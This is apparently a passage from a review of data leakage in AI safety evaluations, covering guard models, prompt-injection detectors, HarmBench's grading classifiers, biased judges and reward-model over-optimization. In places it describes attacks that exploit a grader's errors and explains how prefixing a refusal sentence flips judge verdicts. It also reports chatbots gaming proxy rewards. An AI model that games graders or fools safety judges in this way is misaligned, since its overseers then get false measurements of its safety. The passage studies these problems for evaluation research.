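A guard model trained on a study's test prompts can distort the results even when it isn't the system being tested. If researchers use it as a baseline for a new detector, the new detector can look worse by comparison. If they use it as a filter in front of a chatbot, the chatbot may look safer than it would on prompts the guard model hadn't seen.

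### How PL-Guard got into a Polish classifier's training data

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a small Polish encoder to flag text as hateful, vulgar, sexual, criminal or related to self-harm. Their 26,248 training texts came from existing datasets and synthetic prompts. Before reporting results on six public benchmarks, they searched their training and validation data for every benchmark text, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing.

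| Benchmark | Texts | Found in their data | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL-Guard | 900 | 899 | Excluded it |
| PL-Guard, adversarial version | 900 | 765 | Excluded it |
| KLEJ CBD (cyberbullying) | 1,000 | 149 | Tested on the other 851 |
| BAN-PL (posts from a social network) | 24,000 | 461 | Tested on the other 23,539 |
| HateCheck-PL | 3,815 | 0 | Kept all of it |
| PolyGuardPrompts-PL | 1,725 | 0 | Kept all of it |

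PL-Guard had looked like the ideal benchmark because people had labelled it by hand and it included 200 safe texts. The same qualities made it attractive as training data. Both of its test splits were in the training data under source names that identified them as test splits, but the team did not notice until it ran the audit.

Without the audit, the team could have reported that the classifier detected unsafe text on PL-Guard with an F1 of 0.997 and wrongly flagged only 1% of safe texts. On PolyGuardPrompts-PL, which had no matches in the training data, its F1 was 0.562 and it wrongly flagged 35.7% of safe prompts. The difference doesn't measure how much the overlap inflated the PL-Guard scores, because PolyGuardPrompts-PL is machine-translated and defines harm differently.

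Górski and colleagues left a small overlap between their training and test data. They needed a dataset with both harmful and safe text to set the cutoff for each category. The only suitable one they had was a validation set in which 213 of the 4,495 distinct texts (4.7%) also appeared in the training data. They set the cutoffs on half of it and tested on the other half, where F1 averaged 0.952 across the categories. Even if accuracy were 20 points higher on the overlapping texts than on the rest, the overlap would raise overall accuracy by only about one point.

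Górski and colleagues kept 851 texts from KLEJ CBD after exact matching, but near copies of training texts may remain because the same collection also supplied training texts. They also couldn't audit the guard models they used for comparison, including HerBERT-PL-Guard, which scored 0.816 on PolyGuardPrompts-PL. It may be the better model, and the benchmark's labels are closer to the categories it was trained on, but exposure to the test prompts could also have raised its score.

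Other teams have found little overlap between their training and test data. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports that its guard model's training data shares no run of ten or more words with two benchmarks for AI agents, and *StepGuard* (2026) found few close matches between its training and test instructions.

### A perfect score on 50 prompts

In *GuardNet*, Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) tested an openly available ProtectAI classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override a chatbot's instructions. The classifier scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on their own set of 50 prompts, which they say overlaps with public data, and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. They interpret this as evidence of memorization.

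The size of the overlap is unknown because Neves and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 prompts match ProtectAI's training data. They acknowledge that the language model that wrote the prompts may have reproduced publicly known attacks.

The zero also has a simpler explanation that doesn't require memorization. ProtectAI's classifier looks for attempts to manipulate a chatbot, while JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are plain requests for harmful help. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested the same classifier on other datasets and found that it flagged 73.6% of the jailbreak prompts but none of the plain harmful requests.

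A detector's F1 also depends on its cutoff. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) runs borrowed detectors at their makers' cutoffs and doesn't compare their F1 with that of detectors trained for the study, because a difference may reflect the cutoffs rather than the detectors' capability. Neves and colleagues describe the classifier's F1 of zero as the best they found by varying the cutoff, but a full search would have included a cutoff low enough to flag every prompt. Because half of the 200 JailbreakBench prompts are harmful, that cutoff would have given an F1 of 0.667. The classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.600, so its scores ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones slightly more often than chance.

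Neves and colleagues disclose partial leakage in the evaluation of their own detector, GuardNet, which scored 0.92 on the 50 prompts and 0.714 on JailbreakBench. Exposure to test prompts during training may explain some of the difference, but so may the choice of cutoff. GuardNet scored 0.77 on the 50 prompts with the standard cutoff of 0.5, and the 0.92 comes from the best of the other cutoffs tried on those same prompts. The 0.714 also uses the best cutoff for its test set, and it is only slightly higher than the score from flagging every prompt.

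### Public and new prompts in Young's comparison

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that the large drops may come from training on public benchmarks, but acknowledges that the experiment can't prove it.

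The inference from these drops to contamination depends on three premises:

1. Accuracy on the two sets is comparable, because they contain a similar mix of harmful and harmless prompts.
2. The guard models' training data included the public prompts but not the new ones.
3. A guard model trained on neither set would do equally well on both.

If all three held, the drop would estimate how much exposure had raised the public score.

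The public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless ones. Because the mix is so different, a filter that labeled every prompt safe would score 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the new one, an apparent loss of 32 points.

Young's published totals allow a rough correction. The table compares the reported drop with the share of harmful prompts each model caught, calculated from those totals. The shares are ranges because Young doesn't report results for the ten new harmless prompts separately.

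| Guard model | Reported drop in points, all prompts | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

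LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop almost disappears, since the model misses nearly four out of five harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard-8B still loses more than 50 points, so the mix of prompts can't explain its result.

The small drop for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B is also weak evidence of good generalization. Young reports that it correctly refused 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, so more than a third of its answers must have counted as neither. In 11.1% of its responses, it wrote an ordinary chatbot answer instead of a safety label.

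It is hard to check whether Qwen3Guard was trained on the public prompts. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes 1.19 million training examples, some labelled by people and some synthetic. Qwen3Guard's developers generated synthetic prompts from seed prompts, but their description of the data doesn't name the sources, which could easily include public jailbreak prompts.

*WildGuard* (2024) more specifically lists 9,491 prompts from named public collections, mainly Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where researchers can start looking for overlap. *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports that IBM also used HH-RLHF prompts, along with other open-source and synthetic data. Avoiding public data therefore can't explain the smaller drop for one Granite model.

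The weakest premise is that the public and new prompts are equally difficult. Young describes the public prompts as explicitly harmful and easy to match to known patterns, and says the new ones require understanding context. A guard model that was not trained on the public prompts should therefore also do worse on the new ones. Young also acknowledges that prompts written for the study may favor styles expected to succeed.

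Within the public data, error rates depended heavily on the type of prompt. Across all the models, they were 9% to 28% on JailbreakBench's harmful categories but 57% on jailbreak prompts that another group had collected online in 2022 and 2023. Both datasets were public, so being available for training doesn't by itself make prompts easy to classify.

The scoring could also have lowered Qwen3Guard's results in particular. The model has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context, but Young mentions only safe and unsafe labels when describing how the answers were read. Subtle prompts are likely to get the third label. When Górski and colleagues tested a smaller Qwen3Guard on BAN-PL, counting "controversial" as a warning raised its F1 from 0.263 to 0.623 but also raised the false-alarm rate from 7.8% to 46.8%.

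Young's comparison is good evidence that a high score on public prompts doesn't guarantee a high score on subtler ones. It can't show how much of Qwen3Guard's drop, if any, comes from exposure to the public prompts during training.

### What a matched set of new prompts would need

A matched set would consist of new prompts that closely resemble the public ones. For each public prompt, a writer would create a new one with the same kind of purpose, a similar length and format, and an equally obvious intent. Plain harmful requests and harmless conversations would each be matched with new prompts of the same type, which would preserve the ratio of 800 to 500. The same people would label both sets under the same policy without knowing which prompts were new.

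The writers would have to create the prompts after the guard models' release and keep them private until the test. They also couldn't choose prompts by checking which ones the guard models miss, since that selection would itself lower the models' scores.

Two checks would show whether the matching worked. Researchers could train a simple classifier to tell the public prompts from the new ones. If it did much better than chance, the sets would still differ in style. Researchers could also test a guard model whose training data is known to exclude both sets. If that model's score fell 4 points on the new prompts and Qwen3Guard's fell 15, the 11-point difference would be a better estimate of inflation than the full 15.

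The set would also have to be larger than Young's. At accuracy near 90%, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points with 800 harmful prompts in each set, but between 5 and 6 points with only 135 new harmful prompts.

### Holding out whole datasets

Researchers who train their own detectors can keep a whole dataset out of training and use it as the test. Fomin did this with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which he combined to make 17. For each dataset, he trained a logistic regression on language model vectors from the other 16 and tested it on the one he had left out.

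Using vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, the detector had an ROC-AUC of 0.996 when Fomin split the prompts at random and 0.912 when he held out whole datasets. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Duplicate prompts across datasets don't explain this drop. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact copies in other datasets, and all of these prompts were harmless. When he held out a dataset, copies of its prompts in other datasets stayed in the training data. If these copies had any effect, they probably made the drop look smaller.

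Cues that identify a dataset are a more likely cause. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a detector can often predict a prompt's label by recognizing its dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the same vectors. But single-label datasets don't fully explain the drop, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on average across five datasets with a more even mix of labels. Fomin also tested a related detector by removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, and its ROC-AUC barely changed. He therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the drop.

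Near copies within a dataset could also contribute. One dataset consists of about 10,000 attempts to get a chatbot to reveal a password, and some are probably close variants of each other. A random split can put one variant in the training set and another in the test set, while holding out the whole dataset removes both from training. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) groups near copies and keeps each group on one side of the split.

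Using all three kinds of split on the same data would separate these effects better. The drop in performance between a random split and one that groups near copies together would show how much the near copies helped. Any further drop from holding out the whole dataset would come from dataset cues, unfamiliar kinds of prompt, or both.

Holding out a single dataset can leave similar data in training. Accuracy on two datasets of plain harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, averaged 71.1% when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when he held out both. To show that a detector recognizes a new kind of harm, researchers therefore need to hold out every dataset that covers it.

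Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested reliance on wording more directly. They trained similar detectors, which scored above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets. GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content in the malicious prompts with something harmless but kept the sentence structure. A detector trained on AdvBench and harmless instructions, using vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, recognized only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased these altered prompts, the detector recognized 96.0% of them as harmless.

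The detector was evidently reacting to the phrasing. It may not have relied only on a cue shared across the dataset, because some altered prompts may be near copies of individual malicious prompts in the training data. Repeating the test only with prompts whose originals were never used in training would remove that possibility.

Other studies combine several of these precautions. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) trains on three public datasets and tests on others, including harmless prompts with suspicious wording. The kinds of attack also change between training and testing, so a drop in performance can't be attributed to wording alone. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluate a detector on 16 public benchmarks. They hold out one dataset at a time, search for near copies across datasets and test paraphrased prompts. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) tests its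 model on some datasets absent from training and on the official test splits of datasets it was trained on. Reporting results for these two groups separately would give some indication of how much it helps to have trained on data from the same source.

Researchers can't hold a dataset out of a guard model that somebody else has already trained, which complicates these comparisons. Fomin's detector was not trained on the dataset used to test it, but the guard models he compared it with may have been. LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of the plain harmful requests, compared with 69.7% for Fomin's detector at its standard cutoff. LlamaGuard is designed for such requests, so it may really be better at detecting them, but exposure to these public datasets could explain part of its lead.

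The same problem affects the language models that supply the vectors. Meta may have trained Llama on some of the test datasets. Fomin's results therefore show how well the small classifier transfers to another dataset, but not that the dataset was new to the whole detector.

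## Classifiers and judges that grade the experiment

Exposure to the test data can change how many grading errors a scorer makes and whether those errors favor one of the methods being compared.

HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks meant to make chatbots do harmful things, is a well-documented example. It lists 510 harmful behaviors, such as writing a program that secretly records keystrokes. For each behavior, an attack produces prompts, a chatbot responds, and a classifier decides whether the chatbot did what the attacker wanted. The share of prompts that succeed is the attack success rate. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) sets aside 410 behaviors for testing and leaves the other 100 for developers to tune their attacks and defenses on.

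### A grader trained on the held-out behaviors

Mazeika and colleagues made the classifier by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B Chat in 15 rounds. In each round, a pool of 10 to 20 chatbots wrote 10,000 to 15,000 responses, and GPT-4 labelled them. The researchers added the responses on which GPT-4 and the current classifier disagreed to the fine-tuning data, then trained again. The responses covered all the behaviors in HarmBench, including the 410 held out for testing. (A separate program grades the copyright behaviors by looking for copied text, so the classifier grades only 330 of the 410.)

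Despite this exposure, HarmBench's split still tests whether an attack or defense works on behaviors its developers didn't tune it on. The exposure probably makes the grading more accurate, because a grader has to know what counts as a success for each behavior. For the keystroke recorder, code with bugs counts, but a general discussion of such programs doesn't. Labelled responses to the same request teach the classifier this distinction, and the responses it later grades are new.

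The classifier agreed with people on 93.2% of about 600 responses. A GPT-4 grader from earlier work that wasn't fine-tuned on HarmBench agreed on 88.4%. The two graders also had different instructions, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of exposure. Mazeika and colleagues had tuned their GPT-4 prompts on the same human-labelled responses, so the 93.2% may be slightly too high.

Neither figure is strong evidence of how well the classifier grades responses to new behaviors, because the human-labelled responses are all to HarmBench behaviors that were used in its fine-tuning. A team that uses the classifier to grade responses to 50 behaviors of its own can't assume 93% agreement with people. To estimate how much agreement drops on new behaviors, someone could repeat the fine-tuning without a tenth of the behaviors and compare the classifier's agreement with people on those behaviors and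 on the rest.

Better average accuracy also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between methods. Suppose two attacks each succeed 40% of the time, and the classifier catches 97% of the successes from both. If it wrongly counts 5% of the first attack's failures as successes and 20% of the second's, the measured success rates are 41.8% and 50.8%, a nine-point gap between equally successful attacks. This could happen because the responses used for fine-tuning came from hand-written prompt templates. An attack that produces responses similar to those may be graded more accurately than one that produces strange responses, even on the same behaviors.

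### A second classifier for developers

The risk is greater when an attack uses the grader while searching for a successful prompt, because it can then succeed by finding the grader's mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues point out that two earlier attacks, PAIR and TAP, checked their attempts with the same classifier that later graded them.

HarmBench therefore forbids using its test classifier in this way and provides a validation classifier instead. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned the validation classifier from a different base model, Mistral 7B, on half of the test classifier's fine-tuning data. It agreed with people 88.6% of the time. They counted 51 errors by the validation classifier and 41 by the test classifier, with 26 in common, and concluded that the two classifiers differ enough to keep the test valid.

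The numbers are slightly inconsistent. On about 600 responses, 41 errors match the reported 93.2%, but an agreement rate of 88.6% would mean about 69 errors, not 51. The overlap is large with either count, since two classifiers that made unrelated mistakes would share only three to five.

Suppose an attack keeps trying until the validation classifier reports a success, and 100 of these successes are false. If the test classifier repeats the mistake as often as it did on the human-labelled responses (26 times in 51), it will accept about half of them. If the two classifiers' errors were unrelated, it would accept about seven. These estimates are rough because the published counts combine harmless responses that a classifier flagged with harmful ones that it missed, and only the first kind of error helps an attack.

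Some of the shared errors may occur on responses that are hard for anyone to judge, or on which the human label is wrong. But both classifiers also learned from GPT-4's labels, and the test classifier's fine-tuning data included all of the validation classifier's. So although the test classifier can expose an attack that exploits a quirk of Mistral 7B, it is much less likely to expose one that exploits a mistake in GPT-4's labels. To check this, people could label the final responses from attacks that used the validation classifier and see whether the test classifier makes more false alarms on them than on responses from other attacks.

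### The same responses under different graders

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the HarmBench test classifier with three small chatbots instructed to act as judges. All four graded 596 of HarmBench's human-labelled responses, with the majority vote of three people as the correct label. Precision is the share of flagged responses that people also called harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses the grader flagged. The last column, calculated from Gao's results, gives the attack success rate that each grader's labels would produce.

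| Grader | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

Changing the grader can change the result from 3% to 53% on identical responses. Gao didn't tune the judges' instructions or test a frontier model, so the low recall may not apply to stronger judges. The 88.4% agreement for GPT-4 suggests that it doesn't.

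Gao recommends dedicated classifiers over chatbot judges. All the evidence for this comes from behaviors in the HarmBench classifier's fine-tuning data, so that classifier's lead might shrink on behaviors that are new to every grader.

The judges' errors also depended on the style of the response. When Gao added a sentence of refusal before harmful text that a judge had correctly flagged, the three chatbot judges changed their verdict in 39% to 88% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the HarmBench classifier. A defense that only taught a chatbot to apologize before complying would look effective when graded by those chatbot judges.

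To correct for false alarms, Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision. That works here, since 53% × 0.835 is 44%, close to the 45% that people found. But precision depends on how many responses are really harmful. The HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. If a defense cut the true success rate to 5% and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would report 20%, and Gao's correction would give 17%. A correction based on the error rates themselves gets the right answer:

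true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

Here that is (20 − 16) / (97.4 − 16), or about 5%. The false alarm rate can change too, and 16% is probably too high for a well-defended chatbot, which mostly gives plain refusals that are easy to grade. The hand-labelled sample that Ludwig and colleagues call for should therefore include responses from every method being compared.

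### When the grader's score is the truth

In some experiments, the grader can't be wrong because the researchers define its score as the truth. They do this to study over-optimization, in which a chatbot trained against a reward model keeps scoring higher on it while its answers get worse. Measuring this with human raters would take an enormous number of labels.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. The gold model labeled the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these labels and held out the other 10%. They then used a proxy to train a chatbot or to pick the best of n answers, and scored the results with the gold model. As they optimized harder against the proxy,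 its score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

For picking the best of n answers, they found that the gold score follows a simple curve:

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the chatbot's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and selection beyond that point makes the answers worse. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, where d is about 2.4, and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2.

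This experiment holds out some pairs to test whether a proxy can predict the gold model's choices on new pairs, and the larger values of n to test the formula outside the range used to choose it. Neither tests the gold model. Even if the gold model was trained on some of the prompts, its scores on them are still the standard by definition, so the overlap doesn't inflate any results within the experiment.

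The gold model and the proxies all started from GPT-3 models, and the proxies also learned from the gold model's choices. This matters when researchers apply the result to people, because the models may share errors that people don't make. If both overrate long answers, for example, a chatbot that learned to ramble would score higher on both even as people found its answers worse. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models may keep their results from transferring to real settings. If so, over-optimization against human preferences could start earlier than their curves suggest.

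*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) removed part of this connection by taking its gold model from AlpacaFarm, a public set of tools and data for such experiments, and building its proxies from Pythia, a separate family of language models. Over-optimization still occurred, so it doesn't depend on the gold and proxy models having the same base. The prompts also came from AlpacaFarm, so they may share sources with the gold model's training data.

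Using a gold model from a different family is particularly useful for testing their remedy. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and penalized answers on which the proxies disagreed. Because all five have the same base model, they can share its blind spots, which the penalty would miss. A gold model from the same family might also miss them.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, show how a model's ancestry can complicate a comparison between methods. They trained chatbots to write stories using two kinds of proxy judge, one that reasons in writing before giving a verdict and one that gives its verdict immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on stories written by people, but in seven of eight matched settings the gold judge gave higher peak ratings to chatbots trained with the immediate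 judges.

The gold judge also gives immediate verdicts, and the researchers trained it with the same method as the immediate proxies. All the judges and chatbots come from the Qwen3 family. The result may therefore reflect a real advantage of immediate judges, or a preference they share with the gold judge. A check with another judge was inconclusive. It preferred the stories from the immediate-judge chatbots in 42 of 80 comparisons, and it was also a Qwen3 model that gives immediate verdicts.

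The gold judge prefers reasoning proxies on human stories, which seems to be evidence against a shared bias. Raychev and colleagues suggest that both could occur, because fine-tuned judges may revert to their original model's preferences when a chatbot's writing drifts away from the stories they trained on. The researchers propose testing this by comparing the gold judge with the model it was built from, on human stories and on chatbot stories from early and late in training.

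The same 1,000 story pairs were used to validate the gold judge and the proxies, and they also supplied the prompts for evaluating the chatbots. The gold judge's training excluded these pairs, so it wasn't tested on its own training data. But unusual features of the pairs could affect all three evaluations, so the evaluations can't independently confirm each other.

### Judges that favor related models

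A judge can also favor a chatbot that was trained on the outputs of a model related to the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Preference Leakage*, using "student" models trained on answers from a stronger model. They distinguish three ways the judge can be related to that stronger model. The two can be the same model, one can be derived from the other through further training or training on its outputs, or both can belong to one family, such as different versions of GPT.

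In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of a student model on each model's answers. The three larger models then judged the students against each other on two public sets of test questions.

The leakage score compares a student's win rate under its related judge with its average win rate under both judges. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average is 50%, and its win rate under GPT-4o is 20% higher than that. Li and colleagues calculate the same figure for Gemini's student and average the two. The table gives their results for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

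| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Answers from a model trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Answers from a model trained on the judge's outputs, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect isn't universal. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the teachers, the score was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. This may mean that neither judge favored its own student, or that the judges have similar preferences, since the score doesn't measure a bias they share.

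Much of the effect seems to come from style. The judges were poor at recognizing their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their distinctive style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was also lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems, and higher on writing and programming.

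The score also depended on how students were trained. It was 23.6%, the figure in the table, when they learned to imitate the stronger model's answers, and 5.2% when they learned from its choices between pairs of answers.

Unlike item overlap, preference leakage can occur even if neither the judge nor the student has trained on any test question. A search for matching text can therefore miss the bias, and new test questions won't remove it. Item overlap in a grader can even be helpful, as it probably is in HarmBench, whereas preference leakage favors one of the models being compared.

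This bias can arise in safety studies that train a chatbot on refusals written by GPT-4o and then ask GPT-4o which chatbot is safer. Li and colleagues tested general questions, so their scores don't show how large the bias would be in such studies. Harm labels may depend less on taste than a choice between two essays does, but a single polite sentence changed many of the verdicts from Gao's judges.

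Li and colleagues also tried to correct the bias using comparisons that people had labelled. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose a related student than wrongly rejected one. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step reduced the difference only from 17.8 to 15.6 points, and paraphrasing the answers increased it to 18.7. Adjusting the scores with a separate held-out set reduced it the most, to 7.3 points.

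## How common the problem is and how much it changes results

Nobody has published a count of alignment papers that reuse a model already trained on the papers' held-out data. The known cases, such as the Skywork reward models and the AWA1 image splits, were found because somebody checked one particular dataset, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often. Kapoor and Narayanan's long list of papers with leakage doesn't provide a rate either, because their categories don't separate reused models from other sources of leakage.

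The closest evidence comes from research on language model security, and from medicine and remote sensing, where a few teams have measured overlap item by item.

### What Chasing Shadows counted

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 papers for nine common faults, including data leakage. The papers appeared in 2023 and 2024 at eight leading conferences, four on security and four on software engineering. A keyword search found more than 1,000 candidates. Evertz and colleagues kept those whose main contribution depended on a language model and that either tested such models for security or safety or used them for a security task, such as finding flaws in code.

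The sample is only loosely related to alignment research. Just 14 of its papers fall under "generative AI safety", and these include work on phishing, hate speech and watermarks. The sample also leaves out preprints and company reports, where much alignment work appears.

Two reviewers rated each paper independently and then resolved their disagreements. They looked for models trained on test data or on information that would not be available in real use.

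| Rating for data leakage | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Affects the whole paper | 15 (21%) |
| Partly present | Affects some of the results | 5 (7%) |
| Likely present | Probable, but without explicit evidence | 27 (38%) |

These ratings add up to 47 of 72 papers, or 65%. One passage in the paper gives 57%, but the slides Evertz and colleagues presented in 2026 give the same count of 47 of 72. The 57% may be a mistake, since 27 is 57% of 47.

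More than half of the 47 papers are therefore cases of possible leakage. Typically, the test set was online before the cutoff date of a model trained on web-scale data. The developer could have collected it, but the crawl may have missed it or a filter may have removed it.

Under the guidelines, reviewers should rate overlap as "present" even without clear proof if researchers widely assume that a model's training data include the source, as with Wikipedia. The ratings also don't separate overlap in borrowed models from leaks in a team's own fine-tuning data. So the 20 papers (28%) rated present or partly present aren't a lower bound on the number with exposed components.

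The reviewers often disagreed about leakage. Their agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with an average of 0.55 across the nine faults. Papers probably say too little about training data for two readers to reach the same answer. Only ten of the 47 papers discussed leakage.

Evertz and colleagues also tested for leakage in PrimeVul, a dataset of security flaws from well-known public software projects. Language models could easily have trained on the same code. The researchers gave seven models the first half of 100 functions and of 100 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to their changes. No model completed any of them, even approximately. The researchers conclude that leakage is unlikely here, although a reviewer who knew only that the code was public might well have rated it likely. The test may also miss exposure, because GPT-3.5 Turbo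 still reproduced none of the original messages after they fine-tuned it on 1,000 commit messages.

### Leaking a test set on purpose

Evertz and colleagues also measured how much leakage can change a score. They used PrimeVul and two similar datasets, where the model's task is to decide whether a function contains a security flaw. For each dataset, they fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small language model for code, on 60% of the data and kept 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They trained five more versions with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test set added to the training data.

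Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 kept rising almost linearly with more leakage. The F1 scores are plotted on a scale from 0.6 to 1 but not listed. If the scores without leakage were at least 0.6, leaking the whole test set can't have added more than 0.4.

This is much better evidence of inflation than a comparison between easy and hard items, because the versions without leaked items serve as matched controls. Extra training data probably explains little of the first jump, since adding a fifth of the test set enlarges the training set by only about 7%.

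But the exposure was unusually strong. The model was trained on the leaked functions with their labels for ten passes and tested immediately afterwards. A borrowed encoder may have been trained on a test item only once, without its label, and long before the end of training. Bordt and colleagues found that the effect of early exposure can fade almost completely. The 20% leak therefore produced its gain of 0.08 to 0.11 under conditions that favor a large effect, and a typical component could produce a much smaller gain.

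Unplanned overlap can still coincide with large differences in results. *LessLeak-Bench* reports that StarCoder-7B, a language model for code, solved problems in the APPS programming benchmark on the first try 4.9 times as often when the problems had leaked into its training data. Part of this difference could arise because the leaked problems were easier, since there was no otherwise identical model that hadn't seen them for comparison. The amount of overlap also varies by benchmark, reaching 55.7% for BigCloneBench and 100% for QuixBugs. High rates are unsurprising for code benchmarks because, as *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication* (2024) points out, many code datasets draw on GitHub, which contains a lot of duplicated code.

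### An overlap matrix for pathology models

Counting overlap is easier when every item has a reliable identifier. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, studied models that answer questions about microscope scans of tissue. Many of the scans come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection that gives each scan a code identifying its hospital, patient and slide. By matching these codes across eight training datasets and four benchmarks, they calculated what share of each benchmark's patients and hospitals also appeared in each training dataset. The table shows five of the 32 combinations.

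| Training data | Benchmark | Patients also in training | Hospitals also in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-Bench training split | WSI-VQA test | 100% | 100% |
| SlideInstruction++ | WSI-VQA test | 66.3% | 94.7% |
| SlideInstruction++ | SlideBench-VQA | 0% | 85.5% |
| WSI-VQA training split | WSI-VQA test | 0% | 100% |
| SlideInstruction+ | SlideBench-VQA | 0% | 11.0% |

WSI-VQA has separate training and test patients, but every hospital in the test set also supplied training scans. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so this overlap weakens any claim that a model will work at a new hospital. Zhang and colleagues report patient overlap of 92.3% to 100% in their abstract, but the overlap varies more in their full matrix, where SlideInstruction+, for example, shares no patients with any of the four benchmarks.

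The matrix covers only the data used to teach the models to answer questions. The models also depend on pretrained image encoders, but Zhang and colleagues left out the encoders' training data because developers rarely disclose it. An encoder may therefore have been trained on images from the test patients even where the matrix shows a patient overlap of 0%.

To measure the effect on scores, they compared the accuracy of WSI-LLaVA, a model trained on WSI-Bench, on patients who were in its training data and patients who weren't.

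| Group of test items | Patients in training | Other patients | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy questions | 71.8% of 78 | 64.3% of 14 | 7.5 |
| Uterine cancer | 67.4% of 190 | 61.1% of 36 | 6.3 |
| Uterine and colon cancer | 65.9% of 325 | 62.1% of 58 | 3.8 |
| Diagnosis questions | 64.8% of 233 | 61.4% of 44 | 3.4 |

Zhang and colleagues treat the four positive gaps as independent support for inflation, but the groups overlap. The combined row includes all the uterine cancer items. Without them, only colon cancer items remain, and the model got about 64% of those right for both kinds of patient. In the microscopy row, one more correct answer among the 14 items from other patients would have almost closed the gap. The 3.8-point gap in the largest group has a margin of error of more than 13 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are imprecise.

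Published scores don't follow overlap closely either. On SlideBench-VQA, SlideChat scored 81.2% with no known patient overlap, while PathGen-LLaVA scored 46.5% with 94.3% overlap. The audit is strong evidence that the training and test data share patients, but it does little to establish how much this raised any model's score.

### Brain scans with an unchanged score

In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of duplicates on a larger test. They examined Nickparvar, a widely used public collection of brain scans that each show one of three kinds of tumor or no tumor. They shrank each scan to 64 by 64 pixels and compared every test scan with every training scan. Of the 1,600 test scans, 460 (28.8%) had a near-duplicate in the training split. They then trained nine kinds of image classifier three times each and scored them on the test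 set with and without these 460 scans.

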